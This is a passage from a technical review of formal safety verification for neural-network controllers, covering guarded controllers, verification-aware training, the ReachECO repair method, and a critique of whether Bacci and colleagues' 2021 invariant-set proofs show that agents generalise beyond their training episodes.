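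Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear spring with position x and velocity y:

ẋ = y, ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + u

The starting states form a rectangle with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. A state is bad if either variable is outside the range from −5 to 5. The program first finds the rule u = 0.39x − 1.41y, with an invariant set bounded by a polynomial of degree 4. Of the rectangle's four corners, this set contains only the two on the left. It also leaves out the starting state (2.249, 2), from which the program finds another rule, u = 0.88x − 2.34y. The invariant set for this second rule contains the two right-hand corners but not the left-hand ones. Together the two sets cover the whole rectangle.

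The final controller uses u = 0.39x − 1.41y when the state is in that rule's set, and the other rule elsewhere in the union of the two sets. Each rule keeps the state in its own set, so the state never leaves the union. Neither set alone is a safe invariant set for the whole problem, because each leaves out some of the starting states.

Zhu and colleagues tested guards on 15 plants with 2 to 18 state variables, simulating each for 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. Without a guard, the networks failed in at least one run on eight of the plants, but they never failed with one. On the pendulum, 60 runs failed without the guard, and the guard prevented these failures with only 65 interventions. On an 18-variable oscillator, 371 runs failed without the guard, and the guard intervened 93,703 times, or in about 2% of all decisions. About a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary.

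The network still improved performance. On the cart-pole task, the guarded network took 681 steps on average to reach a steady state, compared with 1,913 for the verified program alone.

But the proof covers the network and the guard together. It would also hold for an untrained network, because the guard would overrule every action that led out of the set, so the proof doesn't show whether the trained network had learned to stay safe. How often the guard intervened gives some evidence of this, but only for the runs in which someone counted the interventions.

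### Training for a proof

Some networks behave well but are hard to verify. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, trained two policies for a simulated vehicle, penalising large computed reach sets more heavily for one than for the other. Simulated runs of the two policies looked almost identical, but the computed sets were much tighter for the policy trained with the heavier penalty, so a fast verifier could prove more about it.

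Their training program computes a sequence of boxes that contain all reachable states, using CROWN, a verifier based on the same kind of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN. It adjusts the policy to bring the boxes closer to a goal, keep them away from obstacles and make them smaller. To encourage an invariant set, it adds a penalty from a chosen step onwards:

‖uₜ₊₁ − uₜ‖ + ‖ℓₜ₊₁ − ℓₜ‖

Here uₜ and ℓₜ are the upper and lower corners of the box at step t. The penalty is small when the box hardly changes from one step to the next, so it also discourages harmless shrinking. A small penalty does not make the box invariant, since the box could still expand slowly. The program therefore has to check separately whether one box lies inside the one before it.

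In the test, the vehicle started near the upper left of a plane and had to reach a square goal region, one unit wide, around (12, 0). Chaudhury and colleagues applied the invariance penalty from step 22 onwards. After training, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, so the step-22 box is invariant. It extends from 8.417 to 13.911 in x and from −0.553 to 0.458 in y. That is about as wide as the goal region but more than five times as long, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal, but not that it stays inside the goal region. Proving safety from the start also requires the boxes for the earlier steps to avoid the obstacles.

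Training took 16,400 rounds. Each round computed boxes for 40 steps, so there were about 656,000 one-step computations in total. The loss levelled off at 1,293. Chaudhury and colleagues warn that penalties of this kind do not guarantee that the finished policy meets its specification.

The method is of little use for assessing a finished agent, because it produces a new policy. In these experiments, the training used only the computed sets, with no reward from simulated episodes.

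### Repairing the decisions that break the proof

Retraining can introduce new faults because it changes the policy everywhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the failed reach-set computation to find the decisions that need to change. Its program, ReachECO, is named after the engineering change orders that chip designers use to patch a finished circuit.

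The program works on controllers that divide the state space into a grid of cells and take one fixed action in each. It builds on the reach-set method that *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) introduced. When a box of states lies within one cell, the action is known exactly, so only the plant's equations need an over-approximation. Kresse and colleagues use networks made of small logic tables. Training adjusts the tables by gradient descent, and the trained network then runs as a digital circuit.

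The difficulty is that the decision that needs changing may come well before the crash. In the cruise-control model, the controller acts every tenth of a second and can brake at up to 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity and far more than a real car can manage. A car closing at 60 metres per second needs 18 metres to stop. If the gap is 17 metres, even full braking leads to a crash in the fifth step, so changing the action just before the crash would not help.

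ReachECO computes reach sets forward from the starting states until one of them might touch a bad state. It then does the following:

1. It looks for another action that keeps the failing box safe for one more step.
2. If there is none, it goes back to the box from which the failing one came and looks for actions that keep that box safe for two steps. It continues backwards in this way until it finds a solution or reaches the start.
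3. It records every safe option it finds. A constraint solver then chooses one action for each cell so that all the recorded requirements hold together, and tries to stay close to the original policy.
4. It recomputes the reach sets from the earliest step that the changes affect.

As it searches, the program collects boxes from which it has shown that a crash is unavoidable. It uses this losing set to avoid searching the same states again.

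If the reach sets arrive at a fixpoint, the repaired controller is safe for all time. If the computation reaches its step limit first, the proof covers only that many steps. The program may also return "unknown", which does not mean that the controller is unsafe. Kresse and colleagues prove that the program always terminates. They also prove that it finds a repair if it tries every action and some controller on the same grid would pass the verifier's test.

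| Task | Controllers | State variables | Failures in simulation before repair | Cells changed | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 | 2 | 12% to 33% of runs | 91 on average, with the losing set known | All time |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | 4 | 0%, 0% and 24% of runs | 5, 0 and 3,309 | Until docking |
| Car with obstacles | 1 | 4 | None in 1,000 runs | 39 | Until the goal |

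In cruise control, the starting states covered about 96% of the states where the cars are approaching each other, the gap is under 100 metres and braking can still prevent a crash. All five repaired controllers reached a fixpoint within 200 steps, or 20 seconds of driving, and none crashed in 1,000 simulated runs afterwards. Safety and performance did not conflict in this case, since mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, and about a third of that rise came from avoiding the 2,000-point penalty for each collision.

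The repairs changed the controllers' output in about 8% of states. Kresse and colleagues also obtained proofs by using supervised retraining instead, with a verifier to check the result, but this changed the output in 97% of states. Further reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping a distance produced no crash-free controller, even in simulation.

These results relied on some prior knowledge. For gaps of up to 100 metres, the program needed either the exact losing set or the hint that full braking is the only alternative worth trying. A search over 11 actions was infeasible because it had to look at least 11 steps ahead. For gaps of up to 30 metres, that search was feasible but took 163 seconds on average without any losing set, compared with 3 seconds with the exact set.

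In the docking task, a spacecraft must approach a dock while keeping to a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. The reach-set computation ran for more than 850 one-second steps, until every trajectory had docked. The task counts as finished at that point, so the proof needs no invariant set and does not cover what happens afterwards. One of the three controllers had failed in 24% of simulated runs, and its repair took about an hour and changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The other two had shown no failures from the same starting region, but only one passed unchanged, and the other needed changes in five cells before the proof succeeded.

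In the car example, it is also unclear what a failed proof means. The car must drive past two obstacles to a goal, and 1,000 simulated runs of the original controller showed no collision. Yet the reach sets included a bad state after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. The simulated runs had almost never visited some of the changed regions.

Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the original controller had a rare fault or the over-approximation added states that the car never reaches. The collision-free runs don't rule out a rare fault, because if one start in 1,000 led to a collision, 1,000 random runs would have a 37% chance of including no collision. Analysing the first three steps more closely might show which explanation is right. Dividing the starting region into many smaller boxes would reduce the over-approximation. If some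 boxes still led to a bad state, one could search for an actual collision by running simulations from those boxes.

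## Which trained agents were proved safe for unbounded time?

In 2021, Bacci and colleagues trained 39 agents on three simulated tasks and tried to prove each one safe for all time with the reach-set method described earlier. These experiments are the evidence for their claim that a verified invariant shows generalisation beyond the training episodes. The tasks are small, with two to six state variables. Each agent is a ReLU network with two hidden layers, of 32 units each for the bouncing ball and 64 for the other tasks. They trained all the agents with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The verification program had 300 seconds per attempt on a four-core computer.

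### The three tasks

The bouncing ball has a height h and a vertical velocity v. Every tenth of a second, the agent either does nothing or hits the ball with a piston, which adds 4 metres per second of downward velocity. In flight, the ball follows

h⁺ = h + 0.1v, v⁺ = v − 0.1g,

where g is the acceleration of gravity. When the ball hits the ground, its height becomes 0 and its velocity becomes −0.9v − 0.1g. The bad state is a ball that has stopped bouncing, which Bacci defines in the thesis as zero height and zero velocity.

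The agent earned 1 for each step in which the ball moved faster than 1 metre per second, and lost 1 each time it used the piston. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps. Training stopped when the mean reward reached 900 or after 5 million steps. The proof had to cover starting heights from 7 to 10 metres and upward velocities from 0 to 0.1 metres per second.

In cruise control, the agent raises or lowers the following car's speed by 0.1 metres per second at each step, while the lead car stays at 28 metres per second. As before, the bad states are crashes. Bacci and colleagues analysed the same 22 agents twice, once with exact readings of the gap and the car's own speed, and once with readings that could be wrong at every step by up to 0.05 metres for the gap and 0.05 metres per second for the speed.

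Episodes were again capped at 1,000 steps. According to the paper, the lead car starts between 40 and 50 metres along the road, and the other car between 0 and 10 metres, at 36 metres per second. One reward function gave 1 for every step without a crash. The other gave 1 − 0.02(d − d*)², where d is the observed gap and d* the desired one. Training lasted at most 20 million steps. With the simple reward, an agent had to average 1,000 in test runs without random exploration before the program attempted a proof. With the other reward, the threshold was −20, which over a full episode corresponds to a typical deviation of about 7 metres from the desired gap. The agents that reached the verifier had therefore mostly done well in capped episodes.

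In cart-pole, the agent pushes the cart left or right. The state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity, and the equations are nonlinear. A state is bad if the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical. Bacci and colleagues used three reward functions:

- 1 for every step until failure;
- 1 minus penalties for the pole's angle, its angular velocity and the cart's speed;
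- the same formula, limited to positive values.

For each reward, they trained one agent with a time step of 0.02 seconds and one with 0.001, then checked all six agents at both time steps. Training episodes were capped at 8,000 steps. Training stopped when the mean reward over the last 50 episodes reached 7,950, or after 20 million steps. No step earns more than 1, so a mean of 7,950 requires each of those 50 episodes to last at least 5,500 steps. Once the mean reward passed 6,500, training also used harder starts, with angles of up to 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees). The proof had to cover only starts with all four variables between −0.05 and 0.05, which for the angle is about 3 degrees either way.

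### The results

The closing step in the table is the step at which the computation reached its fixpoint. Both the closing step and the computing time are averages over the successful proofs.

| Task | Proved safe | Closing step | Simulated time | Episode cap | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 23.7 s | 1,000 steps (100 s) | 40 s |
| Ball, octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 20.3 s | 1,000 steps (100 s) | 47 s |
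| Cruise control, exact readings | 20 of 22 | 467 | 46.7 s | 1,000 steps (100 s) | 171 s |
| Cruise control, noise of 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 22.6 s | 1,000 steps (100 s) | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 27 | 0.027 s | 8,000 steps (8 s) | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 100 | 2 s | 8,000 steps (160 s) | 174 s |

Rectangles and octagons both worked for the ball. Cruise control needed the custom template, and cart-pole needed an octagon over only the pole's angle and angular velocity.

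In every row, the average closing step is well below the episode cap, partly because of the 300-second limit. At the average speeds in the table, 300 seconds is enough for roughly 820 steps of cruise control with exact readings, 550 with noise, and 120 to 170 steps of cart-pole. An agent whose sets needed more steps than the cap to close would therefore usually have counted as a failure and been left out of the average. The program had time to go well past the cap only for the ball.

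The same selection may explain why the noisy cruise-control proofs closed earlier than the others, at step 226 instead of 467. Noise can only add reachable states for a given agent, but just five agents passed with noise, and they may have been the easiest to verify.

At least 15 of the 20 agents proved safe with exact readings were not proved safe with noise. Bacci and colleagues write that only a small fraction of the agents "remain safe", but the method cannot show that an agent is unsafe. Noise also makes the analysis harder. Near the boundary between braking and accelerating, a small reading error can change the network's choice, so the program has to follow both actions. An error of 5 centimetres is small compared with a following distance of 10 metres, so some of the missing proofs may be due to the over-approximation or the time limit. A simulated crash under permitted noise would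 have shown that an agent was unsafe, but the paper reports none.

The samples are also small. If one in five ball agents trained this way could not be verified, all 11 in a sample would still pass about 9% of the time. The two cart-pole rows differ by a single agent. The 45 controllers certified in 2026 are a larger group, but those proofs did not have to cover a given starting region.

Bacci and colleagues report that the reward function did not correlate strongly with safety, so they leave it out of their table. With so few agents, only a large effect would have been visible. Cart-pole had two agents per reward function. In cruise control with exact readings, only two of the 22 agents lacked a proof. If the agents were divided equally between the two reward functions, both agents without a proof would fall in the same group by chance almost half the time.

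They also tried a simpler method based on range analysis, which failed for every agent. It examines the network on its own and computes the ranges of observations in which the network may choose each action. The plant model then allows each action anywhere within its ranges. The method probably failed because the ranges lose too much information about combinations of variables. Suppose a network accelerates at a gap of 5 metres when its car is slower than the lead car, and at 50 metres when its car is faster. Separate ranges for gap and speed would also allow acceleration at 5 metres when the car is faster, so the analysis would predict a crash that the real network avoids.

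### What the agents had to achieve

The cart-pole proofs concern only the pole's angle. The standard task also limits how far the cart may travel, but Bacci and colleagues removed that limit for verification, so a controller could pass however far the cart travels. For example, to hold the pole at a steady 5 degrees from vertical, the cart has to accelerate at about 0.86 metres per second squared in the direction of the lean. After one minute it would be moving at more than 50 metres per second, and on a real track it would have hit the end long before then.

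In cruise control, an agent that always brakes is safe if it starts with enough room, and it would also earn the full simple reward. However, the custom template could not have proved this agent safe, because the template bounds the gap to the lead car from above as well as below. The gap would grow forever, so each new set would contain larger gaps than any before. Every agent proved safe with this template must therefore stay within some finite distance of the lead car. The paper does not give that distance, so the proofs don't show that the agents follow closely enough to be useful.

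The ball task may also have a trivial solution, which is never to use the piston. The printed rule for a bounce applies whenever the height is zero or less, which would keep the ball on the ground after its first impact, so presumably it is meant only for a falling ball. With that correction, the printed equations keep a ball from any permitted start bouncing forever without the piston. Each bounce removes a tenth of the speed, but a flight always lasts a whole number of steps, so the ball falls for slightly too long and can gain almost 1 metre per second. Impact speeds between about 4.4 and 5.4 metres per second form an invariant range, and a ball that arrives faster cannot skip past it to a lower speed.

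The program may handle bounces differently from the printed equations. In a follow-up study, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the ball does eventually stop if it is too low for the paddle to reach. If the 2021 program used the equations as corrected here, the 11 proofs would be little evidence of what the agents had learned.

### An inconsistency in the cruise-control figures

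The printed starting region for cruise control includes states from which no agent could avoid a crash. The smallest starting gap is 30 metres, with the lead car at position 40 and the following car at position 10. The following car is 8 metres per second faster and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. It needs a gap of 8²/(2 · 1) = 32 metres to slow to the lead car's speed, or 32.4 metres with the paper's time steps of a tenth of a second. With only 30 metres, it crashes after about six seconds even under constant braking, when it is still going 2 metres per second faster than the lead car.

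If the starting positions are spread evenly, about 3% of them are too close. A sound method can't prove a region safe if it contains such states, yet the paper reports 20 proofs. Also, if the test runs before verification started from the same region, some would have crashed after six to eight seconds, so an agent with the simple reward could not have averaged 1,000.

The conference proceedings version and section 4.4.2 of Bacci's thesis give the same region. Other descriptions of the task do not resolve the discrepancy. The agent that Bacci and colleagues used to compare templates started from gaps of 20 to 40 metres, but the paper does not give its starting speed. The 2022 study used gaps of 3 to 10 metres and speeds of 26 to 32 metres per second. That region also includes unavoidable crashes, because a car closing at 4 metres per second needs about 8 metres to avoid a collision. But the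 study covered only seven steps, and with steps of a tenth of a second, a car that starts 3 metres behind at that closing speed and brakes at once does not crash until the ninth.

A small change, such as a starting speed of 35.5 metres per second instead of 36 or a smallest gap of 33 metres, would make the 2021 figures consistent. The starting region or another value in the model may be misprinted, or the analysis itself may contain an error. The GitHub repository *SafeDRL*, by the user phate09, provides the trained agents and the verification program, so a rerun could show which values the experiments used. The reported count of 20 out of 22 cannot be correct for the starting region and car model as printed.

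## Does a verified invariant show that the policy has generalised beyond its training episodes?

Bacci and colleagues take each successful proof to settle both the verification question of whether the system is safe for all time and the machine-learning question of whether the agent "has generalised beyond the length of its training episodes". In the introduction to their paper, they make the same claim about the learning algorithm. In the conclusion, they extend it to whole training set-ups, which differ in, for example, the reward function. Bacci repeats both broader claims in the thesis.

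For a single agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training used only episodes of at most T steps.
2. The invariant set proves that no run from the starting states ever reaches a bad state.
3. So the policy also avoids bad states after step T, where no training episode could test it.
4. So the strategy that the policy learned has generalised beyond its training episodes.

If the proof and the plant model are correct, the conclusion about bad states holds. The conclusion that the policy has generalised depends on what "generalised" means, and it assumes that the policy encounters something after step T that it did not encounter in training.

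### Four meanings of "generalise"

| Meaning | What it requires | Does an invariant set prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety past the cap | No bad state at any step after T | Yes, for the starting states and disturbances in the model |
| Sustained reward | The reward per step stays high after T | Only that it stays above the lowest reward in the set |
| Competence in unvisited states | Good actions in states that training never reached | Only safety, and only for states in the set |
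| Distant goals | Success on goals farther away than those in training | No |

An invariant set limits which states the machine can reach, but doesn't guarantee that it performs well in them. If the reward is 1 for every step without failure, the controller earns full reward exactly when it stays safe. Under the other cruise-control reward, 1 − 0.02(d − d*)², an invariant set that lets the gap d differ from the desired gap d* by up to 30 metres guarantees only that the reward never falls below −17 per step.

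A policy can be safe without being useful. In experiments by Pardo and colleagues, a simulated one-legged robot trained without discounting learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for not falling. An invariant set for that policy would prove that the robot stands forever, although its task was to hop forward.

A policy can also earn high reward without being safe. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated walking robots on tasks where each fall brings a 10-point penalty and returns the robot to its start. Over long runs, policies trained without a time limit earned more reward than policies trained in time-limited episodes, because they chose actions that earn more but lead to more frequent restarts.

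Proving that a good event keeps recurring requires more than an invariant set. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) adds a function W that is never negative on the set. The expected value of W must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the event occurs, and W may rise again only when it does. Since W cannot fall forever, the event must keep recurring.

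The saturated controller from the first section, with x⁺ = 1.2x − sat(x), shows the difference. Let the good event be that the state is in [−1, 1], and let W = |x|. On the invariant interval [−4, 4], each step from outside [−1, 1] lowers |x| by 1 − 0.2|x|, which is at least 0.2, so the state reaches [−1, 1] within 15 steps. The interval [−5, 5] is also invariant, but no such W exists there, because a state that starts at 5 stays at 5.

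Abate and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning can supply W. If the reward is 1 whenever the good event occurs and 0 otherwise, and the expected time until the event has a fixed upper limit, then W can be 1/(1 − γ) minus the policy's expected discounted return. They tested this on finite grid worlds, where they could calculate the return exactly. For a car or a robot, a trained network would only estimate the return, and a verifier would have to check that estimate at infinitely many states, as it does for a candidate invariant set.

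### What the proof adds to testing

The argument for the 2021 claim is that a proof covers much more than a test. If none of 1,000 random runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to runs of the tested length, with starting states and disturbances drawn in the same way. In the saturated example, the crash came at step 35, so no number of 30-step runs would have revealed it. An invariant set rules out both rare and late failures, for every starting state and every sequence of disturbances that the model allows.

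A verified invariant's guarantee also doesn't weaken with time, the way probabilistic guarantees often do. *SPoRt* (2025) bounds the probability that a new policy violates its requirement within T steps by ε·αᵀ, where ε is the corresponding bound for a base policy and α limits how far the new policy may depart from that base. With α = 1.05 and an ε of one in 10,000, the bound is about 1.3% at 100 steps. At 200 steps it is about 170%, which gives no information because a probability can't exceed 100%.

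In machine learning, generalisation usually means success on new cases from the same source as the training data. The invariant set fully establishes this for safety, because it extends the result from the starts and disturbances sampled in training to all of them. The 2021 claim, however, is about episode length rather than new cases.

### Does later time bring new states?

Bacci analyses only memoryless policies, and only deterministic ones so that invariants can be found. Such a policy has no access to the step number. If the closed loop is in state x at step 3,000, it behaves exactly as it would have in x at step 30 under the same disturbance. Running past the episode cap therefore tests something new only if the loop reaches new states.

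In the 2021 experiments, a verified invariant mostly did not show that the policy had generalised beyond its training episodes. In every task, the computations closed on average well before the cap on episode length, and from the closing step on, every state lies in a region that the earlier sets already cover. The proof therefore shows that a typical agent meets no new kind of situation after the cap, so it does not test whether the policy could handle one.

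This objection needs care, because an early closing step doesn't mean that training visited the whole region. Training sampled finitely many starts, and the computed sets also contain states that no run reaches. In the saturated example, the state gets closer to zero at every step and never repeats, so strictly speaking every later state is new. But the learning algorithm explores by choosing its actions partly at random, whereas the verified policy always takes the action with the largest output, so training runs may have entered many states that the finished policy avoids.

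A defender of the claim can reply that the policy has to work to stay in a familiar region, because a plant that is allowed to drift reaches new states over time. Wan and colleagues give an example from Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot. While one agent trained without resets, the angle of the robot's front segment drifted from 0 to −50 radians, about eight full turns, within a million steps. The angle had no limit, so the network kept receiving inputs outside the range it had already seen, and the agent never learned to swim well. When Wan and colleagues converted the angles to the range from −π to π, which leaves the physics unchanged, the performance of three of the four algorithms rose by between 347% and 1,608%.

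The custom template for cruise control also leaves out the cars' position along the road, which grows forever. This changes only the proof, because the network never observed the position and so the drift could not affect its actions.

This reply is right about what the policy achieves, which capped episodes alone could not have established. But it supports a weaker claim than the original one, namely that the policy keeps the plant in states it probably already learned how to control during training.

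In other plants, an invariant set could show more. Take the slow version of the saturated example,

x⁺ = 1.001x − sat(x),

with bad states from 2,000 upwards. Suppose every training episode starts at 999 and lasts 1,000 steps. If the network always pushes at full strength, the state falls only to about 997.3 by the end of the episode. Without a cap, it would reach 500 at about step 6,218. Training therefore never tests the network's action at 500, and a network that pushed the wrong way there could still earn full reward. If a verifier proves that [0, 999] is invariant under the trained network, it has shown that the policy is safe in hundreds of units of states that it first meets after the cap.

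The certificate is evidence of safe behaviour in new situations to the extent that the closed loop reaches states that training did not visit. Measuring this would require a record of the states visited in training. A closing step later than the cap would be a useful sign of this, though coarse sets can also close late for other reasons.

Of the 2021 tasks, cart-pole is the most likely to produce new inputs, because the network observes the cart's position and velocity. A cart that keeps drifting in one direction would give the network ever larger positions. Pardo and colleagues point out that observations such as the distance travelled can act as a clock. The network can react to position, so position can affect the pole, although Bacci leaves it out of the template on the grounds that it doesn't affect safety.

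Since the template sets no limits on the cart's position and velocity, a sound proof would have to cover even a cart ten kilometres down the track. These networks would probably fail there, because at a large enough distance the position usually outweighs the other inputs of a ReLU network. The network then outputs the same push whatever the pole does, and a constant push topples the pole. The successful proofs therefore probably depend on the constant M in the encoding of the ReLU units, which can restrict the positions that the analysis covers. If so, the proofs do not cover the distant positions that would have been the most severe test of generalisation.

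### Agents without a proof

The method can only give a positive answer, so the phrase "shows whether" is too strong. An agent without a proof may be just as safe as one with a proof. This is a minor problem for a single agent, since a successful proof remains valid even when other proofs fail.

Pass rates can mislead when comparing training set-ups, because they depend both on how many agents are safe and on how many of the safe ones the verifier can handle. Suppose that 90% of the agents from one set-up are safe and the verifier succeeds on half of those, while 60% of the agents from a second set-up are safe and it succeeds on four fifths of those. The pass rates are 45% and 48%, so the less safe set-up has a slightly higher pass rate. Ease of verification may also have affected the 2021 results, in which Bacci and colleagues report that shorter time steps made cart-pole agents quicker to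 verify, and one more agent passed.

Searching for actual failures in simulation would help, because an agent has failed to generalise if any of its runs becomes bad after the cap. Each agent in a set-up is then counted as proved safe, shown unsafe or undecided. The true share of safe agents lies between the share proved safe and the share not shown unsafe. A comparison between set-ups is sound when these ranges don't overlap.

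### How much the requirement demands

A safety proof can be strong or weak evidence of learning, depending on which states count as bad. In the ball task, for instance, a ball that makes tiny hops forever counts as safe. If an untrained network could meet the requirement, proving that the trained network meets it is only weak evidence of learning.

Running the verifier on untrained networks of the same size would help show whether training is responsible for the passes. If none of 22 untrained networks passed but 20 of 22 trained ones did, training would clearly be responsible. If many untrained networks passed, the requirement would be too easy. The 2021 experiments do not include this comparison.

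However, an engineer can choose a stronger requirement by also declaring large gaps or distant cart positions bad, and then run the same computation. The invariant set also contains more information than the verdict "safe". For cruise control, the final polyhedra give the smallest and largest gap that can ever occur. If these were 5 and 50 metres, a reader would know much more about the policy than that it never crashes.

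### Goals farther away than in training

To reach more distant goals, a policy has to take the goal as an input, which the 2021 agents do not. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that do. They measure how hard it is to get from state s to goal g by a distance d(s, g). This distance may differ from d(g, s), as it does for a trip uphill and back, but a detour through a third state w is never shorter:

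d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

Under one definition, a policy generalises over the horizon if optimal behaviour on nearby start–goal pairs, those with d(s, g) < c, implies optimal behaviour on all pairs. The nearby pairs must cover the whole state space.

They prove in their main theorem that such policies exist. The theorem concerns policies that always take the action that most reduces the distance to the goal. Given a distant goal, such a policy can take the same action as it would for a waypoint on the shortest path there. Suppose the policy is optimal for goals up to distance c, and a goal is less than 2c away. Some waypoint on the shortest path is then less than c away. The policy takes the same action for the goal as for that waypoint, and that action is optimal. The policy is therefore optimal up to distance 2c, and by the same reasoning up to 4c, 8c and so on.

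The argument has the same form as the induction behind an invariant set. Both derive a claim about an unlimited horizon from a local claim that holds at every state. The argument also has the same limitation, since Myers and colleagues explicitly exclude states that the nearby pairs do not cover. The policy meets new combinations of start and goal, but no new states. However, a verifier proves the local claim for an invariant set, while the theorem assumes it.

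In practice the assumption holds only roughly, and success declines with distance. Myers and colleagues write η for the fraction of the success rate that remains when the goal is twice as far away. On a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for a network whose design guarantees the inequality above, and about 0.5 for networks that use ordinary straight-line distance between learned representations. Myers and colleagues treat 0.5 as a threshold because, at or above it, the sum of the success rates over all distances is infinite. Even so, at η = 0.8, ten doublings of the distance leave only 11% of the original success rate.

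They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods generalised better than others, but none did so perfectly. These experiments show that policies can partly generalise to distant goals, but they don't bear directly on safety, because a policy that fails to reach a goal may still never enter a bad state.

### Policies that can tell the time

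In *TAPE*, Pan (2026) tested agents on episodes of up to 64 steps, twice the training limit of 32. The environment is a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step the agent flips one cell, and a hidden rule then updates the whole row. The agent succeeds if all the cells become 0.

All seven types of agent did worse with the longer limit. Under rules from the training set, their success rates fell by about 4 to 6%, for example from 7.3% to 7.0% for one standard algorithm. Under new rules, they fell by about 14 to 15%. Pan describes the drop as 10 to 20%, which matches only the results under new rules, and interprets it as a sign that the agents learned strategies tied to the training length.

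But extra time alone cannot reduce success here. An episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, so a run that succeeds within 32 steps also counts under a limit of 64. Unless the drop is noise, the agents must have acted differently during the first 32 steps. This is probably because they observe t/H, the elapsed share of the episode limit H, which rises half as fast when H is doubled. An agent that observed only the cells would have acted as before, and its success rate would not have dropped. The benchmark therefore shows that including elapsed time in the inputs can make a policy depend on the episode limit used in training, but it doesn't test the memoryless policies that the 2021 proofs cover.

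Pardo and colleagues gave some of their agents the remaining time as an input. They note that the need for this was well known in optimal control, where engineers plan backwards from a fixed end, but largely overlooked in reinforcement learning. This input suits tasks that have a fixed end. If the machine keeps running past the time limit, the remaining time becomes negative, and the network receives values that never occurred in training.

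For tasks without an end, they left out the clock and relied on the estimate of future reward at the cap. In one test, a ball had to push a cube to a target, and then a new target appeared. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target. Over test runs of 1,000 steps, agents trained with the added estimate reached far more targets than ordinary agents. This is evidence that the agents kept earning reward past the cap, which an invariant set alone could not show. "Trained only on capped episodes" can therefore describe very different kinds of training, because with the added estimate the training target includes expected reward after the cap, even though no episode runs that long.

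Memory can also give a network new inputs. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, and this is part of the closed loop's state, so an invariant set has to include it. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes that these networks fail on long sequences because training reached only some of the internal states that can occur. In its experiments, recurrent language models could handle sequences of about 32,000 tokens after just 100 extra training steps in which sequences started from a wider range of internal states. Here too, length appears to cause failures only because it produces new states.

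The proofs described above assume a fixed list of state variables, so they do not cover most language models, which reread all the text so far at every step and therefore have a growing input. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, observe that models often become repetitive when they reason for longer than in training. They have the model summarise its reasoning, discard the original and continue from the summary, which keeps the input short. A small model trained this way with a budget of 16,000 tokens raised its score on a mathematics contest from 40% to nearly 70% when allowed 512,000 tokens. The summaries keep later inputs similar to earlier ones, as a bounded invariant set does for a controller, though without a proof.

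### An experiment with different caps

Bacci and colleagues used only one cap for each task, so their results can't show how the cap affects safety. No published study appears to have trained the same agents under different caps and compared how many a verifier can prove safe. Pardo and colleagues came closest. They trained walking and hopping robots with caps of 300 and 1,000 steps and tested them for up to a million steps, but they measured reward and did not prove anything about safety.

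Cruise control would be a good task for the missing experiment, with starting gaps of at least 33 metres so that every crash is avoidable. Reasonable caps on episode length would be 30, 60, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps. Even a car that always accelerates cannot crash before step 35, so with a cap of 30, a reward of 1 per step without a crash would give every policy the full score and the controller would learn nothing. With a cap of 60, training would include the early crashes. But a car that starts 50 metres behind and brakes slightly too late may not crash until after step 90, so only the longer caps would include most crashes on the first approach.

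If agents trained with a cap of 100 passed as often as those trained with a cap of 1,000, that would be good evidence for the 2021 claim, because it would mean ten seconds of driving are enough to learn behaviour that stays safe indefinitely. If the pass rate kept rising with the cap, safety past the cap would depend on long training episodes, and a proof for one agent would be weak evidence about the training set-up.

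Several other factors change along with the cap, so the experiment would have to separate them:

- Short caps give more restarts for the same number of training steps. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that one algorithm performed much better with short cut-offs, and Wan and colleagues found that occasional random restarts helped in several tasks. A control group should keep the long cap but start its episodes from more varied states.
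- The treatment of the cut-off matters, so half of the agents should train with an estimate of future reward at the cap and half without.
- Removing the cap altogether would not give a neutral baseline. According to *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), the original rewards of some standard tasks may lead to degenerate behaviour when episodes never end.
- Every trained agent should count. In 2021, cruise-control agents had to reach a minimum reward before the program attempted a proof, and such a filter could hide the effect of a short cap.

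The verification would take little computing time. Each group needs about 32 agents for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 60% and 90%. Five caps therefore require 160 agents, and the proofs would take less than 14 hours on one computer if each attempt took no more than 300 seconds. A graded result would give more information per agent than a pass or fail. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) reports the share of the starting region that it can verify, though only for a fixed number of steps.

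Each agent should also drive for perhaps 100,000 steps from many starting states, including some chosen by a search for crashes. These runs would measure sustained reward and help explain why a proof is missing. If agents trained with short episode caps had fewer proofs and also crashed more in long runs, their policies would have failed to generalise. If they had fewer proofs but the search found no more crashes, it would be more likely that short caps produce networks that are harder to verify.

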